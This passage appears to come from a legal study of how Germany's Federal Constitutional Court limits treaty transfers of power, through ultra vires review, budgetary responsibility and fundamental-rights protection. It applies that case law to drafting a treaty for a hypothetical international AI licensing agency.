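The judges also granted the Court of Justice a "right to tolerance of error". They would not replace its interpretation with their own merely because they found theirs more convincing. Even if the reasoning in *Mangold* was indefensible, the ruling had not given the EU a new field of power, so the company's complaint failed.

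This made a successful challenge look unlikely. *Zur Honeywell-Entscheidung des BVerfG vom 6.7.2010* reported a worry that the court had reduced its review to a rhetorical façade. The 2019 banking judgment gave the test somewhat more substance. A breach can be manifest even if scholars disagree about it, and even if the court needs a long and careful analysis to establish it. A shift in powers is significant if the EU would have needed a treaty amendment to act lawfully.

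### The bond programme of 2012

The next major case was about the ECB's response to the euro crisis. In September 2012 the ECB announced a programme called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), under which it would, if necessary, buy the government bonds of eurozone countries in difficulty. The announcement calmed the markets, and the ECB had bought no bonds under the programme when the German court gave its final ruling. The complainants argued that the ECB was conducting economic policy, which belongs to the member states, and that the German government and the Bundestag should have opposed it.

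The Constitutional Court largely agreed with them at first, but as *Honeywell* required, it asked the Court of Justice before deciding. This was its first referral to that court. The Court of Justice upheld the programme in 2015, subject to conditions. For example, the ECB could not announce its purchases in advance, and it had to wait some time after a government sold a bond before buying it, so that governments could not count on the ECB as a buyer.

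On 21 June 2016 the German court accepted this answer and dismissed the complaints, according to its press release, *Constitutional complaints and Jurisdictional proceedings against the OMT program* (2016). The exchange gave the German judges enforceable limits on the programme and left the European judges with the final say on what EU law meant.

### The PSPP judgment

The two courts did not reach a similar compromise over the ECB's next bond programme. Under the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), which began in March 2015, the ECB and the eurozone's national central banks bought government bonds to raise inflation to just below 2%. By November 2019 they had bought €2,088.1 billion worth. German citizens complained, but the Court of Justice upheld this programme too, in December 2018.

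This time the Constitutional Court rejected the answer. On 5 May 2020 it ruled by seven votes to one that the ECB had acted ultra vires, as Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020) reported. The court had never before declared an EU act ultra vires.

The court based its argument on proportionality, the principle that an authority's measures may go no further than their purpose justifies. The ECB is responsible for monetary policy, but bond purchases on this scale also have large effects on the rest of the economy. The court's press release, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), lists several: governments could borrow more cheaply, banks could get rid of risky bonds, savers lost income, and low interest rates kept unprofitable companies in business. The judges held that the ECB had to weigh such effects against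 the expected benefit for inflation, and more carefully the longer the programme lasted. They found no sign that it had done so. In its decisions, the ECB merely asserted that inflation was still too low and that no milder means were available.

The Court of Justice had asked only whether the ECB had made a "manifest" error, and had not considered the programme's actual economic effects when assessing proportionality. The German judges called this approach "simply untenable", partly because the Court of Justice does consider actual effects in almost every other area of EU law. They thought such a light review would let the ECB gradually extend its own powers. They concluded that the European judges had gone beyond their mandate and that the 2018 ruling therefore did not bind Germany on this point.

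The court said, however, that it could not tell whether the programme was disproportionate, because the ECB had not documented any weighing of the effects. It rejected the more serious accusation that the ECB was illegally financing governments, although it had considerable doubts about how the Court of Justice had dealt with that question.

The judges had no authority over the ECB, so they addressed their order to German institutions. The government and the Bundestag had to press the ECB to assess whether the programme was proportionate. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had to stop taking part in the purchases within three months unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision that clearly explained why the programme was proportionate.

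### The documents and the infringement case

The order put the ECB in an awkward position, because the bank answers to the Court of Justice and could not be seen to take instructions from a national court. Bündnis Bürgerwille, a campaign group that welcomed the ruling, predicted in *Successful constitutional complaint against the public sector purchase program (PSPP)* that the ECB would struggle to produce a convincing justification. The group thought the reasons now had to convince the German parliament and government, not just the ECB.

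The matter was settled within the three months, and the Bundesbank continued to buy bonds. The Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of its bond purchases in early June 2020 and published an account of the discussion. It also allowed the Bundesbank to pass internal documents to the German government and the Bundestag. Members of parliament could read the confidential ones only in the Bundestag's secure document office. On 2 July the Bundestag passed a motion that found the ECB's assessment comprehensible. The governing parties had tabled it jointly with the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats.

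Some of the complainants went back to the Constitutional Court because they thought the documents were not good enough, but the court rejected their applications in April 2021. The ECB had therefore satisfied the German institutions by explaining its programme, without having to change it.

The European Commission was still concerned about the precedent, and in June 2021 it opened infringement proceedings against Germany. The Commission can use such proceedings to bring a member state before the Court of Justice for breaking EU law. It closed the case in December after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law and the authority of the Court of Justice. The government also promised to use all the means at its disposal to prevent another ultra vires finding, but it cannot tell the Constitutional Court how to decide.

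### Criticism and defence of the ruling

Many lawyers thought the reasoning was weak. One objection is that Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union applies proportionality to the use of the EU's powers, not to their limits. A disproportionate measure would then be a wrong use of a power the ECB had, and the court would need a further argument to call it ultra vires. The judges replied that if a monetary goal could justify any economic side effect, the ECB's mandate would have no real limit. Another objection is that the judges wanted the ECB to stay out of economic policy but asked it to weigh the interests of savers, tenants and shareholders, which is close to making such policy.

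The ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Honeywell*, which allowed the Court of Justice a right to make mistakes. Judges who accept that right should rarely need to call the Court's work untenable, and competent lawyers can disagree about whether a proportionality test should include economic side effects. The demand that the ECB write down its reasons seems much easier to defend, since no court can review a judgement that nobody has recorded.

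Others worried about the political effects. An essay on Just Money, a website about money and law, called the ruling dangerous because it presented German dominance as democracy while the pandemic was making Europe's inequalities especially painful. Critics also feared that governments hostile to independent courts would copy it, and in 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal did partly reject the authority of EU law.

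In Verfassungsblog's *No Elegy for Ultra Vires* (2026), Benedikt Riedl defends ultra vires review. He points out that courts in Denmark, France, Italy and the Czech Republic have also reserved the right to limit the primacy of EU law. He argues that EU bodies have only the powers that national parliaments gave them, so someone outside those bodies should be able to check whether they have taken more. He compares the PSPP ruling with an earlier German ruling on fundamental rights, which led the Court of Justice to take such rights more seriously. He accepts that Polish and Hungarian courts have abused the doctrine, and proposes that a state that dismantles the rule of law should not be able to rely on the doctrine.

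That safeguard has a gap, because a court under government control would not apply it to itself. But Riedl's own examples weaken the charge that PSPP set a bad example. The Hungarian decision he cites dates from 2016, four years before PSPP, so the German ruling cannot have inspired it. PSPP probably made later defiance easier to justify, which is a real harm but a smaller one than critics suggest.

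### The Egenberger decision

Germany's Constitutional Court could have repeated the confrontation in 2025. *Holy Orders or Higher Law?* (Siebold, 2025) recounts the case of Vera Egenberger, who applied for a job with a Protestant organisation in 2012. The advertisement required church membership, which she did not have. The Court of Justice held in 2018 that national courts must be able to check whether a job really requires membership, and the Federal Labour Court then decided in her favour. The organisation asked the Constitutional Court to disregard the European ruling, arguing that it was ultra vires and violated Germany's constitutional identity.

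The court declined to do so in a decision dated 29 September 2025 and published on 23 October. It found the European judges' interpretation at least defensible and by no means arbitrary. It still overturned the labour court's judgment, because the labour court had not used the room that EU law left it to protect the church's autonomy. *Der Egenberger-Beschluss des BVerfG vom 29. September 2025* (2025), a note by the Bundestag's research service, summarises the new balancing rule, which gives the membership requirement more weight the more a post matters to the church's religious identity.

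Commentators disagree about what this means for ultra vires review. Verfassungsblog's *Kurswechsel im Europaverfassungsrecht* (2025) describes a consistent shift towards a friendlier attitude to European law. Riedl replied that the court had examined the Court of Justice's reasoning thoroughly and would have rejected it if it had been as poor as in the PSPP case. Both readings fit the decision, since the court kept its test and the organisation lost on a point where the Court of Justice had at least given reasons the German judges could follow.

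In Verfassungsblog's *Egenberger* (2025), Mattias Wendel and Sarah Geiger praise the outcome but doubt that a national court is suited to this kind of review. They note that the judges consulted only German-language scholarship when testing whether an interpretation of EU law was acceptable. They also point out that companies and other organisations do not vote, so they cannot rely on the right to democratic self-determination, which voters used in the PSPP case. Organisations can raise an ultra vires argument only if the act also interferes with one of their own fundamental rights. The Protestant organisation relied on religious self-determination, and the car parts supplier in *Honeywell* on its freedom of contract.

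### What a licence refusal would need

An expert licensing board could justify its independence on much the same grounds as the bank supervisors. Judging a training run takes specialist knowledge, developers will lobby hard, and a government may want to protect its country's leading AI company. Making up for the lost control would be harder. The ECB reports to an elected European Parliament, and banks can sue it in the EU's courts. The example agency has neither a parliament nor a court, so its treaty would have to require the board to report regularly to national parliaments on its decisions and let them question its chair. Germany would also need a say in appointing the board, and companies would need somewhere to appeal.

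PSPP offers a guide to what the board should write when it refuses a licence. A letter that simply declared the risk unacceptable and milder measures insufficient would repeat the ECB's mistake. The board should record, at the time of the decision:

- the evidence that this particular run is dangerous;
- the milder options it considered, such as outside testing or a smaller run, and why they would not be enough;
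- the likely effects on the developer and on others who would have used the model;
- why the danger outweighs those effects.

It should also review a refusal at regular intervals, since the court expected more careful weighing the longer the bond purchases went on. Some of the evidence would be too sensitive to publish because it would describe dangerous capabilities or a company's trade secrets. The Bundestag could read this evidence in its secure document office, as it did with the ECB's papers, while the public received a summary.

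These requirements are inferred from a case about EU law, where the treaties require proportionality. The example treaty does not mention proportionality, so the drafters should add it. Otherwise, a German court would have to base the duty to give reasons on something else, most likely the company's fundamental rights.

A single badly reasoned refusal would probably not be ultra vires. It would affect one developer, whereas the bond purchases affected almost everyone in the eurozone, and it would hardly shift the balance of powers between Germany and the agency. An ultra vires finding would be more likely if the board routinely refused licences without giving reasons, or refused them on grounds that the treaty does not mention, such as a model's political views. If the refusals were ultra vires, Germany's government and parliament would have to press the agency to change course, and German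 officials could not help enforce them.

Germany's Constitutional Court might also be less tolerant of the agency than it is of the EU. It has to hear the Court of Justice before it finds an EU act ultra vires, and it tolerates that court's mistakes. If the AI treaty created no tribunal, there would be no other court to hear first. A tribunal could correct errors before they reached the Constitutional Court, and German judges might respect its rulings similarly. But if the tribunal displaced German courts, the treaty could need a larger majority in the Bundestag.

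## Limiting what the state may be made to pay

A treaty can weaken a parliament without giving anyone else the power to legislate or license, by committing the state to payments that nobody can predict or limit. Later parliaments may then keep all their formal powers but lack the money to use them. The Lisbon judgment of 2009 counted taxing and spending among the sensitive areas. The euro crisis soon brought the Federal Constitutional Court a series of cases about how much Germany could promise to pay for other countries.

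In these cases the court protected what it calls the Bundestag's overall budgetary responsibility. The Bundestag itself must take the essential decisions on revenue and spending, including those on money Germany owes under treaties, and must answer to voters for them.

### Guarantees for Greece and the first rescue fund

In April 2010 Greece asked for emergency loans, after its deficit for 2009 had turned out to be almost 13% of economic output instead of 5%. The other eurozone states offered up to €80 billion. Germany's part came from KfW, a state-owned development bank, and the Bundestag authorised the finance ministry to guarantee up to €22.4 billion of it. Two weeks later the Bundestag authorised another €123 billion in guarantees for the European Financial Stability Facility, a temporary fund that would lend to any eurozone country in difficulty. The ministry could increase that sum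 by up to 20%, to €147.6 billion, with the consent of the Bundestag's budget committee.

Five professors and Peter Gauweiler, a member of the Bundestag, lodged constitutional complaints. The Federal Constitutional Court (2011) allowed them, by seven votes to one, to rely on the right to vote. It reasoned that a budget reflects a government's whole policy, because public tasks cost money and revenue limits how many the state can perform. Voting would lose much of its value if the elected parliament no longer controlled that money.

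Scholars had criticised this route to the court since the Maastricht judgment, but the judges kept it and narrowed it. They considered only whether the Bundestag might permanently lose control of the budget, and dismissed as inadmissible the claims that the rescue would cause inflation or change the EU treaties without ratification.

Ordinary state guarantees did not worry them. Guarantees for other countries' debts did, because the conduct of those countries may decide when Germany has to pay. The court therefore set limits that apply even when the Bundestag acts by statute:

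- The Bundestag may not submit to a financial mechanism that could impose incalculable burdens without its prior consent.
- Germany may not join a permanent treaty mechanism that amounts to liability for other states' free decisions, above all if the consequences are hard to calculate.
- The Bundestag must approve every large aid measure individually and keep enough influence over how the money is used.

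The court justified these limits on parliament as a way to preserve the budgetary powers of later parliaments, which an earlier one could otherwise give away.

The judges were much less strict about the amount. The two sets of guarantees came to about €170 billion, more than half of the federal budget. The court said that an upper limit based on the principle of democracy could apply only if paying out would in effect end the legislature's budgetary autonomy for an appreciable time. It accepted the legislature's view that Germany could absorb even a total loss through higher revenue, spending cuts and long-term bonds.

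The court upheld both statutes. The act on the rescue fund required the government only to try to reach agreement with the budget committee before giving a guarantee, but the judges interpreted this as a duty to obtain the committee's consent first, except in urgent cases. The Greek act required the government only to inform the committee. The judges accepted this because the act already fixed the amount, the purpose and most of the conditions.

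### A ceiling for the permanent fund

This fund's permanent successor was the European Stability Mechanism (ESM). It rests on a separate treaty between the eurozone states, which makes it a closer precedent for an AI agency than the EU's own institutions, although the court still treated it as an EU matter. Its members subscribed €700 billion in capital. They would pay €80 billion at the start and the rest if the ESM called for it. Germany's share was €190,024,800,000, about 27%. If the ESM risked defaulting on its debts, its managing director could demand that members pay within seven days.

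Wendel reports in *Judicial Restraint and the Return to Openness* that more than 37,000 citizens asked the court for an injunction to stop the Federal President from signing the legislation. The court usually decides such requests by weighing the consequences of granting or refusing them. This time it also made a preliminary assessment of the law, because Germany could not easily undo ratification. The judges added that avoiding economic and political harm could not justify letting the treaty take effect if a breach of the constitution's democratic core was highly probable.

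On 12 September 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court refused the injunction but attached two conditions. Its press release, *Applications for the issue of temporary injunctions to prevent the ratification* (2012), summarises them.

The first condition concerned how much Germany could be made to pay. Article 8(5) of the ESM treaty limited each member's liability "in all circumstances" to its share of the capital. But under Article 25(2), if one member failed to pay, the fund would make a larger call on all of them, and this clause contained no limit. Someone could argue that the ceiling did not apply then, or that a payment above it did not count because Germany would acquire a claim to repayment. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) thought the ceiling probably did apply, but still required Germany to ensure, under international law, that no clause could create a higher obligation without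 the German representative's agreement.

The second condition was that Germany ensure the treaty's secrecy rules would not keep the Bundestag and the Bundesrat uninformed. The treaty made the fund's documents inviolable and bound its staff to professional secrecy. The judges thought these clauses were probably aimed at outsiders such as financial traders, but the clauses made no exception for parliaments, and other members might interpret them more strictly. The court held that a parliament cannot take responsibility for spending it knows too little about, so Article 79(3) protects the core of its right to information. In June, the court had already found that the government had infringed the Bundestag's right to information about the ESM, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Successful applications in Organstreit proceedings regarding the “ESM/Euro Plus Pact”* (2012).

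Germany also had to declare that the treaty would not bind it at all if these reservations proved ineffective. On 27 September the ESM members issued a joint declaration, and Germany added one of its own. Meeting the conditions had taken fifteen days and had not required reopening the treaty text. This was easy partly because the other governments had little reason to object to a ceiling that the treaty already appeared to contain. A government that asked for a new limit after signature might find its partners less willing.

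### The final judgment of 2014

The Federal Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 18 March 2014, finding that the declarations had effectively ruled out unlimited liability. Germany could take on more liability through a capital increase, but only with the legislature's approval, and international law did not oblige it to agree to an increase.

Under another clause, a member that misses a payment to the ESM loses all its votes until it pays, so the fund could meanwhile take decisions that the Bundestag could not influence. The court accepted the clause but required the legislature to make comprehensive budgetary arrangements, so that Germany could meet every capital call in full and on time and thus keep its votes. The 2012 ruling had said that Germany must pay even a call it disputes and argue about it afterwards.

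Germany's voting weight also counted in the treaty's favour. The court found that, at least for the time being, the ESM could not make decisions affecting the Bundestag's overall budgetary responsibility if the German representatives voted against them. Aid normally requires unanimity, and even the emergency procedure requires 85% of the votes, which the other members cannot reach without Germany's 27%. German law binds the representatives to the Bundestag's decisions.

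Some complainants wanted a two-thirds majority for especially expensive steps, such as a capital increase. The court saw no indication that the requirements for parliamentary approval change with the size of the commitment. An increase in the ESM's capital would neither amend the Basic Law nor change its content by transferring sovereign powers to the EU, so a simple majority is enough.

### Borrowing for the pandemic recovery

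In 2020 the EU's governments agreed to let the European Commission borrow up to €750 billion, in 2018 prices, to help the economy recover from the pandemic. Up to €360 billion was for loans to member states and up to €390 billion was for spending, mainly grants. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected two complaints against the German act approving the borrowing, by six votes to one (*Constitutional complaints challenging the Act Ratifying the EU Own Resources Decision*, 2022).

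Liabilities from the programme could run until 2058. Because parliaments adopt budgets year by year, the judges looked at the largest burden that could fall on Germany in a single year, which they estimated at €21 billion to €28 billion. They considered this significant but not enough to undermine the Bundestag's budgetary powers. If the EU's budget could not cover the repayments, the Commission might ask member states for extra money, but only as a temporary advance in proportion to their shares. The court did not regard this as liability for other countries' decisions.

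Measuring the burden year by year favours large, long commitments. A debt spread over decades can look manageable in each budget and still limit the choices of many later parliaments, whose freedom to decide the 2011 judgment was meant to protect. The court acknowledged part of this problem, noting that existing commitments had already significantly reduced the Bundestag's future financial leeway. It required the Bundestag to keep monitoring how the EU used the money and how the risks developed, and to protect the federal budget if necessary.

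The more contested issue was whether the EU had the power to borrow on this scale. The EU treaties do not specifically grant this power, and at least 37% of the money was for climate goals. The judges found it hard to see how those goals were linked to the pandemic, but they could not clearly rule out that the borrowing was lawful, because the decision limited its purpose, duration and amount.

Justice Müller dissented. He pointed out that the planned borrowing in each of 2021 and 2022 was more than double the EU's regular budget for that year. In his view, the majority listed serious doubts but left every decisive question open, when it should at least have asked the EU's Court of Justice. He also doubted that the programme would remain a one-off, because governments tend to keep crisis instruments after the crisis and the German finance minister had told the Bundestag that this one was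 a step towards a fiscal union.

Müller's objection to the weak test is persuasive, because a court that looks only for obvious breaches will seldom find any. But his dissent was about the EU's powers, and he did not argue that the annual sum was too large for Germany.

### The requirements for a treaty

These cases set a fairly stable rule. The treaty must limit Germany's liability to a definite amount. The Bundestag must be able to foresee what could trigger payment, must approve large commitments case by case, and must have the information to judge them. The European Parliamentary Research Service lists four similar requirements: respect for the Bundestag's budgetary autonomy, its prior consent, its influence on how the money is spent, and limited participation in large rescue packages.

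The rule leaves the amount almost entirely to parliament. The court found no sum too large in any of these cases, and in 2022 it still had not decided whether the principle of democracy sets an enforceable maximum. This restraint is sensible, because judges are no better than parliaments at forecasting public finances, and voters can remove a parliament that gets them wrong. A critic could still object that the rule allows the Bundestag to approve a ruinous sum as long as it specifies the amount.

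### The example agency's budget and a duty to compensate

Suppose the example agency has an annual budget of €500 million and splits the cost among its members as the United Nations does. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets Germany's share at 5.692% for 2025 to 2027, so Germany would pay €28.46 million a year. If the United States and China stayed out and the other members covered the missing shares in proportion to their own, Germany's contribution would rise to about €49 million. In 2022, the court accepted a possible burden of at least €21 billion a year, more than 400 times that amount.

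The amount is therefore no problem, but the power to raise it could be. The example treaty fixes each member's share but does not specify who sets the budget. If the council could increase the budget without limit against Germany's vote, even the ordinary contribution would be open-ended. The drafters could set a maximum in the treaty and require unanimity to exceed it.

Suppose the treaty also requires the members to compensate firms whose training runs are stopped, for example because the council lowers the threshold during a run and the agency then refuses a licence. The members share the cost in the same proportions as the budget, and the treaty sets no maximum. For every €10 million in compensation, Germany would owe €569,200, but nobody could tell the Bundestag how many runs the agency would stop or what each would cost.

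This duty would be much harder to reconcile with the rulings than the fixed contribution. The duty is permanent, its cost is hard to calculate, and it depends on decisions that other states can take against Germany's vote. Germany would owe the money without a new decision by the Bundestag. If the remaining members also had to cover for any that failed to pay, Germany's share could grow well beyond 5.692%, the risk that led the court to insist on a ceiling for the ESM.

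The government could reasonably argue that, at Germany's normal share, total compensation would have to reach about €369 billion in one year before Germany owed €21 billion. The court's ban was aimed at financially significant mechanisms, and the court might not consider this one significant enough. But without a maximum, the government could offer only a forecast, and in 2012 the court wanted a binding limit even though it thought the dangerous interpretation was unlikely.

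A cap would cure the defect. If the treaty limited compensation to €1 billion a year for all members together, Germany would owe at most €56.92 million, or €85.38 million including its contribution to the budget. The clause should state that Germany's limit holds even if other members default, and that only the Bundestag's consent can raise it. A cap in a German statute would not be enough, because Germany would still owe the full amount under the treaty. The drafters would also have to decide what happens when claims exceed the fund. They could reduce every payment in proportion, or make firms wait until the members approve more money.

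The Bundestag would need to know which claims were pending and why the agency had stopped the runs. The agency's secrecy rules should therefore expressly allow governments to pass this information to their parliaments, even when it is confidential.

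## Protecting the rights of those inspected or refused a licence

A treaty can leave a company with no defence against the new agency even if it respects the Bundestag's powers and its budget. When a German ministry refuses a licence, the company can sue in an administrative court and rely on the rights in the Basic Law. When an international body refuses one, the company does not automatically have either option. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore lets Germany transfer sovereign powers only to a body that protects fundamental rights adequately. The court has not required protection identical to Germany's, and most of the cases concern how much weaker it can be.

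### Maize, mushrooms and bananas

The Constitutional Court first set this condition in a dispute over maize. A German trading firm had a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of ground maize but exported only part of that amount, and so lost a deposit of DM 17,026.47 under European rules. The European Court of Justice upheld the rules. A Frankfurt court still thought they violated the firm's rights under the Basic Law and referred the rules to the Constitutional Court.

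In *Solange I* ("as long as", 1974), the Federal Constitutional Court decided by five votes to three to keep checking European rules against the Basic Law's rights. It would do so as long as the European Community, the EU's predecessor, had no directly elected parliament with legislative powers and no written catalogue of rights with a reliably fixed content. Favourable rulings from the Court of Justice provided less certainty than a written catalogue would. The firm still lost, because the judges found that forfeiting the deposit violated none of its fundamental rights.

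In 1976 the German authorities refused another firm a licence to import 1,000 tonnes of preserved mushrooms from Taiwan, again because of European rules. By the time the Federal Constitutional Court decided the firm's case in *Solange II* (1986), the Court of Justice had built up case law on fundamental rights, the Community's institutions had formally promised to respect those rights, and voters had begun to elect the European Parliament directly. The Community still had no binding catalogue of rights, and its parliament had little legislative power, but the German judges considered the progress sufficient. They announced that they would stop reviewing Community legislation as long as the Community generally protected rights to a standard substantially similar to the Basic Law's. The importer therefore could not have the mushroom rules tested against its rights under the Basic Law. Its complaint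 about the Court of Justice's procedure also failed, because the German judges accepted that court as independent and fair.

The banana decision of 7 June 2000 made such challenges even harder. German importers objected to EU rules that restricted cheap bananas from Latin America, and a Frankfurt court referred the rules to the Constitutional Court. The judges declared the referral inadmissible and required anyone bringing such a case to show in detail that European protection of rights had generally fallen below the necessary level since 1986. This requires a broad comparison of European and German protection, so evidence that one regulation is unjust is not enough.

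The court defers because of the Community's record. A new AI agency would have no record, so German judges would at first have to assess it by what its treaty guarantees.

### No fallback to German courts

The condition also applies to bodies outside the EU. In the Eurocontrol case of 1981, the companies relied on Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, which guarantees access to a court. Germany's Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) held that Article 19(4) covers only the acts of German authorities and does not give German courts fallback jurisdiction when protection elsewhere is inadequate. The limit comes from Article 24(1), which does not allow Germany to set up an international body in a way that undermines effective legal protection. That protection need not match Germany's in every respect, because other states would hardly accept such a demand and Germany would often be unable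 to join international bodies.

The Belgian courts met this standard because they fully examined disputes over the charges, and the judges thought a company could reasonably be expected to sue in another western European country. The companies could also wait for Eurocontrol to sue them, whereas a developer refused a licence would have to get the refusal overturned before starting work.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Eurocontrol II* (1981) concerned a programmer in Karlsruhe who wanted a German court to extend his five-year appointment. Eurocontrol's staff rules sent such disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva. His case failed because that tribunal met the minimum requirements of the rule of law. An AI agency could use the same tribunal for disputes with its own staff, but not with licence applicants, because it is an employment tribunal.

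Without a fallback, people can be left with no body that will hear their complaint. The European School in Frankfurt belongs to an international organisation that teaches the children of EU staff and admits other children for a fee. In the 2003/04 school year it raised some fees by more than 30%. A group of parents complained to the organisation's complaints board, whose president said it had no jurisdiction over fees. The parents sued in Frankfurt and won, but two higher courts ruled that the school was immune and that the dispute belonged before the complaints board. The Federal Court of Justice conceded that this left a gap in legal protection.

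The parents turned to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 2009 and lost. In *Zur Gewährleistung effektiven Grundrechtsschutzes bei der Übertragung von Hoheitsrechten auf zwischenstaatliche Einrichtungen* (2018), the court restated parliament's duty to secure effective legal protection when it approves a treaty. German institutions must also work to maintain that protection for as long as the organisation exists, and its appeals body must actually exercise its jurisdiction. The parents seemed to have a strong argument on the last point, but they had not shown that the board's refusal was more than one wrong decision, which would have required analysing its other rulings. They had also failed to submit their school contracts and the refusal itself, or to engage with the German courts' reasoning. The board was reviewing fee increases by 2014, but that came too late to help these parents.

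This result is harsh, because the board and the German courts had each declined to hear the dispute. It shows that the court mainly reviews the system as a whole, so an organisation that generally protects rights can fail an individual without making the approval act unconstitutional.

### What an appeals body must offer

The court described the minimum most fully in a group of cases about the European Patent Office. Companies that had lost patents, or had obtained less protection than they wanted, complained that the office's boards of appeal were not independent. They had filed the first complaint in October 2010. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2022* (2022) dismissed all of them as inadmissible, for several reasons:

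- Companies based in Australia, the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not rely on the Basic Law's substantive rights. These protect companies based in Germany, and those based elsewhere in the EU if they have a sufficient link to Germany. The British company lost its standing when the United Kingdom left the EU while the case was pending.
- The complainants invoked the right to a lawful judge and the right to be heard, but in the Basic Law these rights bind only German courts.
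- They attacked the boards' decisions directly. The Constitutional Court can review only what German institutions did, such as approving the treaty or tolerating a breach of the minimum standard. One of its judges had pointed out this problem in 2018, but the companies did not change their complaints.
- The companies that did have standing failed to show that the boards still fell short after a reform in 2016.

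Before the reform, the head of the boards was a vice-president of the patent office and took instructions from its president. The president also proposed the boards' members, advised on their reappointment and could propose disciplinary action against them. The court doubted that these arrangements met the minimum standard. The reform put the boards into a separate unit whose head answers only to the member states' representatives. Most of the disputed rulings came before the reform, but the court asked whether German institutions had a duty to act now. A company can therefore lose its patent in a ruling by a body of doubtful independence and have no remedy because the body has since improved.

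Under the German Federal Constitutional Court's order on the European Patent Office's system of appeal, German institutions must press for improvement if an organisation falls below the minimum and, if necessary, for a treaty amendment. The court's press release, *Constitutional complaints challenging the European Patent Office’s system of appeal inadmissible* (2023), adds that acts below the minimum are inapplicable in Germany. The order therefore leaves Germany somewhat more room than Kluwer Patent Blog's *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses appeals against the EPO's system of appeals* (2023) suggested when it concluded that Germany had joined the system and was now "stuck to it".

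| | What the appeals body needs | What the court tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Members who take no instructions, have had no part in the decision under appeal, and can be dismissed early only on serious grounds | Appointment by governments for renewable terms, though five years is at the short end |
| Access | A realistic chance of a ruling on the merits | A single level of appeal |
| Scope of review | Power to examine both facts and law, and to remedy a violation effectively | A second level, if there is one, limited to points of law |
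| Hearing | A chance to comment on the grounds and present evidence, with a competent lawyer of one's choice | Procedures that differ from those of German courts |
| Time | A ruling within a reasonable period | No fixed deadline for delivering it |

The court makes an overall assessment, so a single weakness need not be fatal. Its list does not include interim relief, a temporary order while the appeal is pending. But in 2018 the court required review to be timely, and a favourable ruling helps little if it comes after the damage is done. Eurocontrol's staff rules let an employee ask the tribunal in Geneva to suspend a decision immediately. An AI treaty should give those inspected or refused a licence a similar right.

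The minimum can also rise, because the judges interpret it in light of the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They noted that European courts now require a stricter separation between judges and administrators than a few decades ago. An appeals body that meets the minimum at ratification may therefore need reform later.

### The tests in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces the Convention, which binds Germany, Italy, France, Poland and Hungary. An AI agency would not be a party to the Convention, so a company would have to bring its case against a member state. Unlike the German court, the Strasbourg court hears complaints from companies based anywhere in the world.

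The European Court of Human Rights set out its test for immunity in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two British programmers had worked at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt through outside firms. When their contracts ended, they claimed that German law had made them employees of the agency, but the German courts held that it was immune. The Strasbourg court accepted immunity as a legitimate way to protect international bodies from interference by individual governments, but it also asked whether the men had another reasonable way to protect their rights. The programmers lost because they could have gone to the agency's independent appeals board or sued the firms that had hired them.

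The German court considers its own standard equivalent to the Strasbourg one, but the European Schools case fits this test poorly, because the parents had tried the alternative and the complaints board had turned them away. However, the lack of an alternative does not always defeat immunity. In 2013 the Strasbourg judges upheld the United Nations' immunity against relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, although the relatives had no other way to sue it. That case concerned a military mission under the Security Council, so a licensing office could hardly count on the same treatment.

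*Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005) covers what a state does to carry out an organisation's decisions. In 1993 the Irish authorities impounded an aircraft that a Turkish company had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline, because a European sanctions regulation required them to. The judges presumed that Ireland had complied with the Convention, because it had no discretion and the European Community's protection of rights was at least equivalent to the Convention's, by which they meant comparable rather than identical. A complainant can rebut the presumption by showing that protection was manifestly deficient in its case, which the Turkish company did not do.

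A company with an individual grievance may therefore do better in Strasbourg than in the German courts, where it would have to prove a general failing. But its complaint must involve some act by a member state. In 2008 the Strasbourg judges rejected a Eurocontrol employee's complaint about a ruling by the tribunal in Geneva, because no state had taken part in the dispute. The same might happen if the AI agency refused a developer a licence without any German involvement. If German police stopped an unlicensed run, the developer could clearly bring a complaint against Germany.

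### Business premises and trade secrets

Article 13 of Germany's Basic Law protects the home. In 1971, in a case about the inspection of a dry-cleaning business, the Constitutional Court applied it to business premises too, though less strictly. Officials may make routine visits without a judge's order if a statute authorises the visits and makes clear what officials may inspect. The visit must also be necessary for a legitimate purpose and take place during normal business hours. A search, which the court understands as looking for something the occupant does not want to reveal, normally requires a judge's order. Checking a data centre's declared chips against a list would probably count as a visit, while looking for undeclared ones would be a search.

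These rules apply in full if German officials give the orders, as they do when chemical weapons inspectors visit. If the AI agency's inspectors entered on their own authority, Article 13 would not bind them directly. Germany would only have to ensure that the treaty preserved the essence of the right it protects, and exactly what that includes is unclear. The drafters could avoid a dispute over this by writing the German conditions into the treaty.

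Germany's constitutional court protects trade secrets as part of the freedom to pursue an occupation. In 2006 it ruled for Deutsche Telekom, whose competitors wanted to see its cost calculations in a dispute over network charges, because the lower court had given too little weight to secrecy. A leak could harm an AI developer even more, because someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying for the training. Some inspectors may also come from countries with rival developers. The treaty should therefore let inspectors check sensitive material on site but not copy it. The agency's immunity would normally prevent a developer from suing it over a leak, so Germany would also have to accept liability, as it has for chemical weapons inspectors.

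### A developer without a licence

Suppose a company based in Munich applies for a licence to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the example agency refuses because it considers the run too dangerous. The company can rely on the Basic Law even if it has an American parent, because Germany's Federal Constitutional Court looks at where a company has its actual headquarters and ignores the nationality of its owners. If the parent applied from California instead, it could not invoke the Basic Law's substantive rights.

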